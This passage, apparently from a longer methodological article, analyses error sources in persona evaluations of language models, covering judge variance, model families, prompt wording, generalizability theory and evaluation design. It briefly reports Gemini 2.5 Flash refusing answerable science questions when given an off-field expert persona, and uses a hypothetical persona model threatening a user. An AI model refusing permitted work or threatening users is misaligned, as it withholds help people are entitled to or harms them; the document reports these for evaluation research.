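| Consistency across turns | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

All four judges rated Qwen's responses as more complete with the persona. The effects on expert depth and fabrication also had the same direction across judges, although Claude Opus's scores showed almost no gain in depth. For domain correctness and consistency, the direction varied by judge, and Ji and colleagues treat those two results as specific to their main judge.

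The reversal on consistency is more convincing than the one on domain correctness. Based on the effect sizes in the full study, the standard error with 200 pairs should be about 0.08 for domain correctness and 0.06 for consistency, if the other judges' marks vary about as much as Qwen's. With errors of that size, no judge's effect on domain correctness is clearly different from zero, so that reversal could be noise. The gap on consistency is more than half a mark, which is far too large to be noise.

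The 200 pairs don't seem typical of the whole set. With Qwen as judge, Qwen's own gain in expert depth was 0.35 of a mark on these pairs and 0.96 in the full study. A random sample of 200 should have come within about 0.2 of the full figure. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size.

Three people also scored 100 pairs without knowing which response had the persona. On individual checklist questions, their agreement with the main judge gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.70, while their agreement with one another was 0.62. The correlations between their marks and the judge's varied by quality:

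- expert depth: 0.84 to 0.89
- procedural fidelity: 0.82 to 0.86
- domain correctness: 0.78 to 0.84
- consistency across turns: 0.60 to 0.63
- no fabrication: 0.55 to 0.62

Ji and colleagues therefore rely on the exact figures only for expert depth and procedural fidelity. A high correlation between human ratings and the main judge's isn't enough. For domain correctness, people and the main judge largely agreed on which responses were correct, but other judges found a persona effect with the opposite sign.

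The rescoring used responses from Qwen3.5-397B only, which leaves open whether changing the judge would have the same effect on other models. Suppose judge A finds a persona effect of 0.5 on Qwen and judge B finds 0.6. On Claude, they might find −0.2 and +0.3. The interaction between judge and model would be

(0.5 − 0.6) − (−0.2 − 0.3) = 0.4,

and an evaluator needs both brackets to calculate it. Ji and colleagues measured only the one for Qwen. Claude Sonnet's loss of 4.7 points in procedural fidelity could therefore be a real difference between models, or it could come partly from the way a Qwen judge marks Claude's style of role-play. Instruction following avoids the problem because it needs no judge.

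### Five families instead of eight models

Four of the eight models are Qwen models, so a simple average gives one developer half the weight. The four also have similar gains in procedural fidelity, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The standard deviation across the five model families is 7.1 points when Qwen is counted once, as the average of its four models.

With n models whose effects correlate at ρ within a family, the number of independent models they are worth is

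n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

If every family varied internally as little as Qwen, ρ for procedural fidelity would be about 0.94, and the four Qwen models would count as 4 / 3.83, or 1.04, independent models. This estimate of ρ comes from a single family, scored by a Qwen judge, but the four models clearly add much less than models from four separate families would.

With Qwen averaged into one value, the gains in procedural fidelity are 13.7 for Qwen, 10.2 for GPT, −4.7 for Claude, 3.9 for Gemini and 3.8 for Llama. Their average is 5.4 and their standard deviation s is 7.1. The 95% interval for the average over all families is

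5.4 ± 2.78 × 7.1 / √5,

where 2.78 comes from the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The interval runs from −3.4 to 14.2. To predict the result for a sixth family, the evaluator has to add that family's own departure from the average, which replaces s / √5 with s × √(1 + 1/5). That interval runs from −16.1 to 26.9.

| Quality | Average over five families | 95% interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for a sixth family |
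|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −24.7 | −31.9 to −17.4 | −42.4 to −6.9 |
| Expert depth | +7.7 | −2.1 to 17.5 | −16.4 to 31.7 |
| Procedural fidelity | +5.4 | −3.4 to 14.2 | −16.1 to 26.9 |
| No fabrication | −0.7 | −1.9 to 0.5 | −3.6 to 2.2 |

A persona would therefore probably make a model from a new family worse at following strict instructions, but it could make that model's work either more or less complete. Treating all eight models as independent would have hidden this uncertainty, because the interval for procedural fidelity would then run from 2.7 to 14.3 and exclude zero.

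Ji and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for many of these effects on individual models, but those p-values concern how the effect varies across tasks. The largest Qwen model gains 16.1 points with a standard error of roughly 1 point, so the gain on that model is clear. Running more tasks on it would narrow the interval for its own gain, but the interval for a sixth model family would stay almost as wide.

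The calculation assumes that the five families are random draws from a larger population and that their effects are roughly normally distributed, but neither assumption is strictly true. Ji and colleagues picked well-known models, and developers copy one another's methods, so the families may be more alike than random draws would be. Five values are too few to check the shape of the distribution. The Qwen value also averages four models while each of the others comes from one, although here the gaps between families are much larger than those within Qwen.

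A sign test avoids the assumption of normality by counting only whether each family went up or down. If a persona had no consistent effect, each direction would be equally likely, and the chance that all five families go the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. A two-sided sign test on five families therefore cannot reach the 5% level, even for instruction following, which fell in all of them. With six families, the chance of all going the same way would be 3.1%, which is low enough. The interval for instruction following excludes zero because it also uses the size of the drops, which are all large and fairly similar.

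### Siblings and successors

Models from the same family can differ more than the Qwen models in Ji and colleagues' study did. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) compares models from the older Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Personas changed accuracy on reasoning tasks most at 7 billion parameters, and the effect was close to noise at 14 billion. Their effect on instruction following stayed large at every size. A researcher who tested only the 7-billion model would have overstated how much personas affect reasoning in the 14-billion model.

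How closely siblings agree also depends on what the evaluator measures. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models from six families a questionnaire with 30 questions about moral values, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Every model answered each question ten times as each of 100 personas, at a temperature of 0.1. The team then calculated two numbers for each model:

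- Robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the ten repeated answers, so a model that keeps giving the same answer scores high.
- Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the 100 personas' average answers to a question, averaged over the 30 questions, so a model whose answers depend heavily on the persona scores high.

| Family | Models | Robustness | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
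| Claude | 2 | 92 to 108 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2 | 10 to 28 | 0.81 to 1.04 |
| GPT | 5 | 10 to 14 | 0.66 to 0.83 |
| Llama | 2 | 4.4 to 4.6 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3.3 to 4.1 | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Grok | 2 | 3.3 | 0.77 to 0.92 |

Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness, measured on a logarithmic scale, so a second Claude model adds little to a test of robustness that already includes one. Family accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, which wasn't significantly more than the 36% (5/14) that sorting the 15 models into six groups at random would account for on average (p = 0.137). The two Gemini models differ in susceptibility by 0.23, more than half the range across all 15 models.

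Costa and colleagues conclude that susceptibility doesn't clearly depend on model family and probably comes from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They attribute robustness to the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. They can't test either explanation with their data, because families differ in both stages. The study also had two models in most families, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of family on susceptibility.

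Personas could still affect models differently despite the narrow range of susceptibility, because susceptibility measures how far apart the personas' answers are, whatever their order. If a general's persona answered 4 to a question about authority and an artist's answered 2 on one model, and the reverse on another, both models would be equally susceptible.

Results can also change between versions of the same model. DeepSeek V3.1 was more robust than V3 (4.08 against 3.27, with standard errors of 0.16 and 0.07). GPT-4.1 Mini was more susceptible than GPT-4o Mini (0.83 against 0.66, a difference of about three standard errors). Both newer versions were still much closer in robustness to their predecessors than to the Claude models. Testing a successor is therefore a weak check on whether a result holds across model families, but a score from the old version may be out of date for the new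 one.

In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including two successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash. They asked 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader test. Each model answered every question 25 times per prompt, at a temperature of 1. Some prompts described a world-class expert in a field such as engineering, and others a layperson, a young child or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

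On MMLU-Pro, expert personas improved only Gemini 2.0 Flash. The engineering expert raised its accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, with an interval from 3.3 to 14.8, and the other four expert personas also raised it. All five comparisons share one baseline, but the gains are unlikely to come from that baseline being low by chance, because the toddler and layperson personas scored below it. A study of Gemini 2.0 Flash alone, with 7,500 responses per prompt, could have reported that expert personas improve accuracy.

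Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no significant gain from any expert persona. That alone doesn't prove that the two versions differ, because an effect can be significant in one model and narrowly miss significance in another. The science questions give clearer evidence that 2.5 Flash reacts differently to personas. When its persona was an expert in the wrong field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.6 of the 25 trials per question, usually citing a lack of expertise.

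The young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the science questions by 9.8 points (p = 0.005), the only significant gain on those questions for any persona and model. Basil and colleagues call it a quirk of the model, but it could also be due to chance. Eight personas on six models would make 48 comparisons, and on average about one of them would show a significant gain at the 5% level even if no persona had any effect. A gain with a p-value of 0.005 or lower would appear in roughly one in nine such sets of comparisons if the comparisons were independent.

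A model's version can change without its name changing. The Kimi K3 endpoint, for example, stopped claiming to be Claude within three days. Basil and colleagues gave dated identifiers for three of their models, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, so a later team can at least tell whether it is testing the same release.

### Error margins from another model

The number of times an evaluator has to repeat a question also depends on the model. In Costa and colleagues' robustness figures, repeated answers had an average standard deviation of about 0.01 on the 0-to-5 scale for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most robust model, and about 0.30 for Grok 4. The number of samples needed for a given standard error is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so Grok 4 would need roughly a thousand times as many as Claude.

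Sensitivity to wording varies between models too. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 41 persona conditions, including one with no persona. They tested every combination of four persona prompt phrasings, four question formats and three temperatures, for a total of 48 settings. They give the number of models as four in one place and five in another, and report results for five.

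| Model | Average accuracy | Typical difference in accuracy between two settings | Share of questions right in all 48 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1% | 3.7 points | 0.04% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 3.0 points | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 points | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.8% | 1.0 points | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 1.6 points | 47% |

The last column counts only questions that the model got right in at least one setting with the same persona. This measure is severe because a model that gets a question right 95% of the time, independently in each setting, would get it right in all 48 only about 9% of the time. The differences in accuracy are easier to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are similar in size and accuracy, but changing the setting shifted Llama's accuracy three times as much.

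The format of the question generally mattered more than temperature or the phrasing of the persona prompt. For every model, the best and worst personas changed between a setting that Guerra-Solano and Li had identified as stable and one they had identified as unstable. With so many personas, some are probably almost tied, so small random changes can put a different one first. The two settings also differed in temperature, persona prompt and question format, so the comparison can't show which of these changed the order.

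Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested whether persona effects measured on one model could predict those on another. They used 57 persona attributes and seven pairs of open models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Persona effects could be predictable within a model without carrying over to another. When the researchers took the pattern of effects from one model and adjusted only its overall strength, its predictions for the new model were usually worse than those of a simpler rule fitted to the new model. With a second adjustable number, the borrowed pattern was neither significantly better nor significantly worse than the simpler rule. Both methods need persona data from the new model, so an evaluator still has to test it.

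## Adding up the sources of error

A published persona score combines the effects of the seed, the wording, the items, the judge and the model. If these errors are independent, their variances add, so the largest source dominates. If one source has a standard deviation of 0.5 and another has 0.1, the total is √(0.25 + 0.01), or about 0.51, and removing the smaller source would only reduce it to 0.50. An evaluator therefore needs to know the size of each source before deciding what to repeat.

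### Generalizability theory

Test designers have the same problem with people, since a pupil's essay mark depends on the topic and the marker as well as on the pupil. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory, which handles all these influences in one calculation, in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan covered it in a 2001 textbook. The theory treats the topics and markers in one exam as draws from a wider set that the examiners could equally well have used. The variance component of a facet, such as topic or marker, measures how much scores vary across that wider set.

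A researcher first collects data in which the facets vary, ideally in every combination, and estimates the components. The researcher then uses these estimates to predict the error of other designs, such as one with twice as many items or three judges instead of one.

A facet counts as a source of error only if the claim extends beyond the levels tested. A developer who will only ever deploy one model can treat the model as fixed, so differences between models add no error, but a researcher writing about language models in general has to count those differences as error.

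Which errors count also depends on how the score is used. A judge that is equally harsh on every model can push them below a pass mark without changing their ranking, so the theory counts this harshness only in the absolute error. If the judge is harsh on only some models, the ranking can change too, so the harshness also counts in the relative error.

### The error in one model's score

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, used this theory to work out the error in an ordinary benchmark score. Their model treats each mark as a sum of five parts: the tested model's average, an effect of the item, an effect of the particular response, the judge's offset and a residual. With I items, K responses per item and J judges who mark every response, the variance of the average score is

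σ²(item) / I + σ²(response) / (I × K) + σ²(residual) / (I × K × J) + (σ²(judge) / J) × (N − J) / (N − 1),

where N is the number of judges in the full panel.

The first term reflects differences in difficulty between items, and only more items reduce it. Responses to the same item also differ, but the average includes I × K of them, so their variance shrinks faster. The residual differs from mark to mark, and its variance shrinks fastest. The judge's offset is the same in every mark that judge gives, so averaging over items and responses doesn't reduce it, and its variance is divided only by J, the number of judges.

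The last factor accounts for drawing judges from a finite panel without repeats. It equals 1 for a single judge and 0 for the whole panel, because Zhu and colleagues define each offset as a difference from the panel's mean.

They estimated the components on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers are marked from 1 to 10. Five models answered every question ten times, and the same five judged all the answers. For GPT-5.2's answers, the components were 0.634 for items, 0.076 for responses, 0.564 for the residual and 0.339 for judges.

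| Responses per question | Judges | Item term | Response term | Residual term | Judge term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0079 | 0.0010 | 0.0071 | 0.3390 | 0.596 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0079 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.3390 | 0.590 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0079 | 0.0010 | 0.0035 | 0.1271 | 0.374 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.0079 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 0 | 0.101 |

Collecting ten times as many responses reduces the standard error by 1%, while adding four judges reduces it by 83%. The judge component is smaller than the item component, but with 80 questions and one judge, the item component is divided by 80 and the judge component is not reduced at all.

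The formula slightly overstates the benefit of repeated sampling. Its residual includes cases where one judge is unusually harsh on one question, and averaging ten answers to that question wouldn't remove the harshness. But even if the whole residual came from such cases, the second row would rise only to 0.595.

A more important qualification is that the zero in the last row is true by definition, because the five judges together reproduce their own mean. If an evaluator instead treats the five as a sample from all the judges that someone might reasonably use, the factor (N − J) / (N − 1) drops out and the variance estimate needs the usual small-sample correction. The standard error with five judges is then about 0.31, three times as large.

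Neither figure measures distance from the truth, because a bias shared by all judges also shifts every panel's mean. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 models rated transcripts of primary-school maths lessons. Their ratings agreed more with one another than with those of trained observers. Combining the models made the ratings a worse guide to how much the pupils learned.

### Rotating judges

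Five judges can split the questions between them, so a panel doesn't have to cost five times as much as one judge. In the scheme that gives *CyclicJudge* its name, the evaluator shuffles the questions and assigns them to the five judges in rotation, so each judge marks 16 of the 80. The judges' offsets from the panel's mean all have equal weight in the average, so they cancel, just as they do when all five judges mark every question.

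With GPT-5.2's components, the standard error for 80 marks falls from 0.596 with one judge to 0.126 when five judges rotate. Having all five judges mark every answer lowers it to 0.101 but takes 400 marks. Shuffling the questions matters because benchmarks often list them by topic, and one judge could otherwise mark most of the mathematics questions.

The saving assumes that all judges cost about the same. Rotation also makes scores on individual questions hard to compare, since a low score may only mean that the question went to a strict judge.

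Zhu and colleagues tested how often each scheme changed the winner. They drew 5,000 resamples with five marks per question and compared the top model in each with the top model in the full data. A single judge chosen at random produced a different winner in 51% of resamples. Having all five judges mark the same answer reduced this to 27%, and rotating them over five different answers reduced it to 20%, because five answers carry more information than one. With 50 marks per question, rotation changed the winner in 0.2% of resamples, while the single judge still changed it about half the time.

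Some of these reversals matter little, because the top two models had panel means of 8.75 and 8.72, and a developer who picked the wrong one would lose almost nothing. But single judges also ranked the other models differently from the panel. Their average rank correlation with the panel was 0.72, compared with 0.98 for rotation.

The effect was smaller on the second benchmark, MindEval, which simulates 50 ten-turn therapy sessions and scores them from 1 to 5. A single judge changed the winner in 20% of resamples, and schemes with several judges never did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that specialised marking criteria leave judges less room to favour their own style. A simpler explanation is that the best model led by 0.50 on MindEval and by 0.03 on MT-Bench, so a judge's scores must be much further off to reverse the order on MindEval.

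Offsets don't carry over from one benchmark to another either. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, so an evaluator can't measure a judge's offset once and subtract it on every benchmark.

Neither benchmark tests personas. The formula should apply to a persona score from one model with one persona prompt, but the sizes of the components could be quite different.

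### What cancels in a persona effect

A judge's constant offset cancels out of a persona effect when the same judge marks both conditions, but the judge's own reaction to in-character writing doesn't. Let s₁ and s₀ be the average marks that a panel would give with and without the persona. Judge j has an offset o(j) and adds a further h(j) to the responses with the persona. The difference is

(s₁ + o(j) + h(j)) − (s₀ + o(j)) = s₁ − s₀ + h(j).

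Suppose judge A gives 4.0 with the persona and 3.4 without it. Judge B scores everything half a mark lower, giving 3.5 and 2.9, so both find an effect of 0.6. Judge C scores like B but takes another 0.4 off the in-character responses for theatrical language. It gives 3.1 and 2.9, an effect of 0.2. The half mark cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but the penalty for theatrical language, which is an interaction between persona and judge, does not.

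A judge's leniency cancels out of the comparison only if the scale leaves room for the improvement. A lenient judge who already gives 4.8 out of 5 without the persona can't record an improvement of 0.6. An evaluator who rotates judges should have the same judge score both responses to an item, so that any strictness specific to that item also cancels.

The effect of a persona is the difference between the scores with and without the persona prompt. Item difficulty cancels out of this difference if both conditions use the same items, and so does the tested model's general score level. Random variation in the responses doesn't cancel. The wording of the persona prompt doesn't either, because the condition without the persona has no such prompt, so anything the wording adds to the score stays in the effect.

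The MT-Bench scores give an idea of how much judge error cancels when scores share a judge, though they are for models rather than personas. In Zhu and colleagues' averages for each model and judge, about three fifths of the judge variance comes from offsets that apply equally to all five models, and these cancel when models are compared using the same judge. The other two fifths depends on which model wrote the answer. For example, four of the judges scored Gemini 3 Flash 0.11 to 0.19 higher than GPT-5.2, but the fifth, GPT-5.2, scored itself 0.47 higher, a reversal that constant offsets can't produce.

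An interaction can be larger than the effect under study. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, gave four judges nine kinds of instructions, one of which assigned the judge an expert role. The kind of instruction accounted for 1.2% of the variation in marks, and its interaction with the judge accounted for 5.6%. Translating the instructions into the language of the marked text raised Gemma 3's average mark by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Part of this difference arose because Gemma gave unusually low marks with the plain instructions, which served as the baseline. An unusual baseline on one model would distort a persona effect in the same way.

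Zhou and colleagues studied 57 persona attributes and found that persona effects interact with prompt wording. They fitted a rule to earlier prompts to predict persona effects. When the wording changed, this rule predicted the effects worse than a rule refitted to the new prompt, in all six models tested. The old rule often remained useful when only the examples in the prompt changed.

### A variance formula for the persona effect

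Suppose an evaluator tests M models, W wordings of the persona prompt, J judges and I items, with K samples per item, in every combination. Each response with the persona has its own counterpart without it. The variance of the average persona effect is then approximately

σ²(persona × model) / M + σ²(persona × wording) / W + σ²(persona × judge) / J + σ²(persona × item) / I + σ²(sampling) / (M × W × I × K).

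The first component measures how much the persona effect varies from model to model, and the next three do the same for wordings, judges and items. The sampling component is the variance of the difference in score between one response with the persona and one without it, including the judge's random error. A full version would add interactions among three or more factors. For instance, one judge might give a persona lower scores only when Claude plays it. Each such term is divided by the product of the numbers of levels of the factors involved, here M models × J judges, so it usually shrinks quickly once there are several of each.

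This example uses invented standard deviations for a persona effect on a scale from 1 to 5: 0.30 for models, 0.20 for wordings, 0.25 for judges, 0.50 for items and 0.80 for sampling. All four designs use 50 items.

| Models | Wordings | Judges | Samples per item | Responses with the persona | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.45 |
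| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.23 |

For the first row, the variance is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.0625 + 0.005 + 0.0128, or 0.210. Sampling has by far the largest standard deviation but contributes only 0.0128, because even the smallest design averages over 50 pairs of responses. The last three designs collect the same number of responses, and the one that spreads them over models, wordings and judges has about half the error of the one that repeats a single combination. If its three judges take turns marking responses, it also needs no more marks than the single-combination design.

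If the claim concerns only the one model tested, the model component no longer counts as error. The standard error of the second design then falls from 0.45 to 0.33, and most of the remaining error comes from the judge and the wording.

### What one level of each facet hides

A study that uses a single wording or judge can't separate that wording's or judge's contribution from the general persona effect, and the same is true of a single model. With only one of each, a measured effect of 0.5 is equally consistent with a general effect of 0.5 and no interactions, and with a general effect of zero to which the wording adds 0.2 and the judge 0.3.

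The evaluator who chose the second design would not notice the problem, because they could estimate from the data only how much the effect varies between items and between samples. Those two terms give a standard error of √(0.25 / 50 + 0.64 / 1,000), or 0.075. For a measured effect of 0.5, the evaluator would report a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.65. Including all the components widens the interval to between −0.37 and 1.37.

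A second study doesn't necessarily show where the error comes from. If another team uses a different model, wording and judge and finds an effect of 0.1, any of the three changes could explain why its result differs from the first. To separate their effects, someone has to test combinations of the models, wordings and judges.

In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge gave exactly the same marks each time, as Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's judges did at temperature 0, so its reliability coefficient was perfect but uninformative. The paper proposes rewording the judge's instructions rather than repeating them, because marks can vary between wordings even when each wording always produces the same marks. It acknowledges that its estimate is imprecise because its design has only three wordings.

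### The ceiling on what repeated runs can buy

Researchers who test models on programming have put a number on the limit of repetition. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. An automatic checker decided whether each program worked, so there was no judge model to add error. The variance of a model's score over N problems with R runs each is

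(σ²(between) + σ²(within) / R) / N.

The between-problem part reflects that a model can solve some problems and not others. The within-problem part reflects that it may solve the same problem in one run and fail in the next. Unlimited runs remove only the second part, so they can reduce the variance by a factor of at most

1 + σ²(within) / σ²(between).

The median ceiling was 1.34, with a range of 1.05 to 1.71 across models. Confidence intervals narrow with the square root of the ceiling, so unlimited runs would narrow them by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that would benefit most. At the median ceiling, five runs already give about 11 of those 14 percentage points. More runs help so little because, on average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, and repeating those problems adds nothing.

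Zhou and colleagues found that treating all 495 runs of a model as independent produced intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to rank.

The exact ceiling doesn't apply to persona evaluations. Most models generated their programs at a temperature of 0.3, and at a higher temperature the runs would differ more, so repetition would help more. Items on which a model stays in character about half the time would also raise the ceiling. But persona evaluations have other error terms that repetition doesn't reduce, and these lower the ceiling. For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench with one judge, unlimited responses would reduce the standard error from 0.596 to 0.589, or by about 1%. In the invented persona example, unlimited samples would reduce the error of the smallest design by 3%.

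Another reason to do two or three runs is that a single run can't show how much of the spread between problems is due to chance. Zhou and colleagues estimated the ceiling from two or three runs on half the problems and checked it on the other half. The average error was 0.18 to 0.27, compared with 0.16 with all five runs. A small pilot can therefore show whether more runs are likely to help.

### Estimating the components for personas

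None of the persona studies discussed here has varied models, persona wordings and judges together on open-ended tasks and published all the error components. The role-prompting experiment by Ji and colleagues comes closest for judges and models. The spread of its persona effects across judges and across model families gives rough estimates of two components. Both are standard deviations in marks on the 1-to-5 scale, with the Qwen models averaged into one family.

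| Quality | Across four judges | Across five model families |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural fidelity | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Expert depth | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Domain correctness | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Consistency across turns | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| No fabrication | 0.09 | 0.05 |

A second model family would probably reduce the error in procedural fidelity and expert depth scores more than a second judge would. For consistency, the judge matters at least as much as the model family. The same evaluation may therefore need more models for some scores and more judges for others.

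These figures are crude estimates that include sampling noise. With four judges, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly four times the estimate. The judge column uses responses from only one Qwen model, and the family column uses marks from only one Qwen judge.

Sampling noise is a particular danger when the component is small. Suppose five wordings of a persona prompt each lead to refusals exactly half the time. With four samples per wording on one item, the observed refusal rates will still have a standard deviation of about 0.25, which an evaluator could mistake for an effect of wording. The evaluator can correct for this by estimating the noise from the disagreement between samples with the same wording and subtracting it, which requires at least two samples per wording.

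*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction can change a conclusion. Judge models chose between two answers under many wordings of the instructions. Without the correction, a Qwen model seemed more sensitive to wording than a Gemma model (0.025 against 0.019 on the paper's measure). The correction lowered Qwen's figure to 0.005 but Gemma's only to 0.018, because Qwen's verdicts had been more random.

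When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, Qwen became far more consistent in a separate comparison of repeated calls, but its corrected sensitivity to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected figure stayed at 0.055 because the noise fell by as much as the real effect of wording rose. Using temperature 0 to stabilize persona scores may likewise make the choice of wording matter more, although Feng and colleagues did not test personas.

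Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) varied most of the questionnaire prompt at once in *The Unsampled Truth*. They gave 13 small open models five personas and crossed these with five versions each of the persona's wording, the instructions, the questions and the answer symbols. In most models, changing the instructions or the answer symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the question. On many questions, these four supposedly irrelevant choices together explained more variation than the persona. Much of the remaining variation came from interactions, meaning that the effect of one choice depended on the others.

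This is consistent with the 92% that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attributed to the persona, because their ADHD personas were designed to differ in what the questionnaire measured. Schwager and colleagues used general descriptions of people, who may not differ much in personality, and their models had at most 14 billion parameters. The components, in points on the scale, are more useful than such percentages for predicting the error of another study.

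Even a large design can fail to separate some sources of variation. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) had two language models rewrite complaints in the voices of different personas, each representing the person complaining, and measured how the rewriting changed a decision system's probability of awarding money. Persona effects that appeared with both rewriting models accounted for 1.6% of the variation among versions of the same complaint, while the choice of rewriting model accounted for 47%. Another 39% was specific to one combination of complaint, persona and rewriting model. Most of that 39% probably comes from chance differences in wording, but some could be a real persona effect that only one rewriting model brings out. Separating the two would require several paraphrases for each persona from each rewriting model.

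## How much replication each claim needs

If a model playing Darth Vader threatens a user once, an evaluator knows that the model can do so. The evaluator doesn't yet know how often it happens, whether other models would do the same, or whether Vader is a riskier persona than Voldemort. These claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| This model can behave this way under this prompt | One saved response that a person has read, with the exact prompt, model version and settings |
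| This model tends to behave this way | Dozens of independent items at the temperature users get, several wordings of the persona prompt, and a judge that agrees with human raters |
| This persona has this effect on models generally | The same evidence from at least six model families, with the effect shown for each |
| One model or persona ranks above another | The same items, wordings and judges for both, and an interval for the difference that excludes zero |

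The minimum is six families because a sign test can't reach the 5% level with five, even if all five agree. Comparing two named models doesn't require other families, but anything that affects the two differently, such as a judge that scores one model's style higher, can reverse the result. To say that Vader is riskier than Voldemort on models generally, an evaluator needs the evidence in both of the last two rows.

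One response can prove that a behaviour is possible, but a test that finds no cases can only put an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 300 independent responses with no cases, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That result applies only to the kinds of prompt in the test.

### What a single run can establish

A single run is often the right choice. One run is enough to show that a behavior can occur, and a small trial run can reveal that the judge misapplies the rubric or that half the responses are empty. A developer who will deploy one model with one persona prompt doesn't need to test other models or wordings, since users will never see them.

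There is a statistical argument for single runs too. Suppose the budget covers B responses in total, with R runs on each of B / R items. The variance of the average score is then

(R × σ²(between) + σ²(within)) / B,

where the two components measure variation between items and between runs of the same item. This grows with R, so each response is best spent on a new item. With the typical components that Zhou and colleagues measured on programming problems, 20 problems with five runs each would give a standard error twice as large as 100 problems with one run each.

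The argument assumes that new items cost nothing. If an item costs c(item) to create and a response costs c(response), the best number of runs is

R = √(σ²(within) × c(item) / (σ²(between) × c(response))).

By Zhou and colleagues' figures, a second run becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a response, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. A language model can write a persona item for little more than the cost of a response, but items that a clinician has to write and check could easily cost enough to justify several runs.

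A single run over many items can give a valid interval for the average on new items, because random variation in the responses already adds to the spread between items. But it can't show how much the score would change if the same items were rerun, and it gives no information about other wordings, judges or models. A single run is therefore not enough when a claim is about "Darth Vader" rather than one exact prompt, about threats rather than what one judge labels as threats, or about models in general. For a deployed product, it is no longer enough once the provider updates the model or the developer edits the prompt. It is also weak evidence when the score is close to a pass mark, since a rerun could fall on the other side.

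### Designing the evaluation

An evaluator should start by writing down the claim and the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose the claim is that a villain persona makes chat models in general give more harmful answers, and an increase of less than 20 percentage points wouldn't change anyone's decision. The evaluation then only has to detect increases of at least 20 points.

The next step is a small pilot in which every model gets every wording and every item. With 3 models, 4 wordings, 20 items, 2 samples and 2 conditions (with and without the persona), it takes

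3 × 4 × 20 × 2 × 2 = 960 responses.

In the condition without the persona, the four wordings are paraphrases of a neutral prompt, which control for the effect of rewording. If three judges mark every response, the pilot also needs 2,880 judge calls. Rotating the judges would cut those calls by two thirds, but then no two judges would mark the same response, which makes it harder to tell whether a low mark comes from a strict judge or a weak response.

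A pilot this small estimates some variance components very badly. The table gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate, assuming the effects are roughly normal and free of other noise.

| Number of models, wordings, judges or items | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 to 3.7 |
| 6 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| 15 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
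| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 |

The pilot thus measures variation between items fairly well, but agreement among three models is weak evidence that models agree in general. If each of the three comes from a different family, the pilot also can't separate differences between families from differences within them.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well pilots predict the error of a later evaluation, using school maths problems built from templates. When the pilot covered 6 original questions, the predictions were typically off by between −38% and +20%. With 15 questions, the range narrowed to between −11% and +16%, and Qiu recommends at least 15.

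Earlier results can sometimes replace a pilot. Qiu found that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, results from three earlier systems predicted the error for a typical new system nearly as well as results from ten. But individual systems differed a good deal from the typical one, so an evaluator should recalculate the error once the new results are in.

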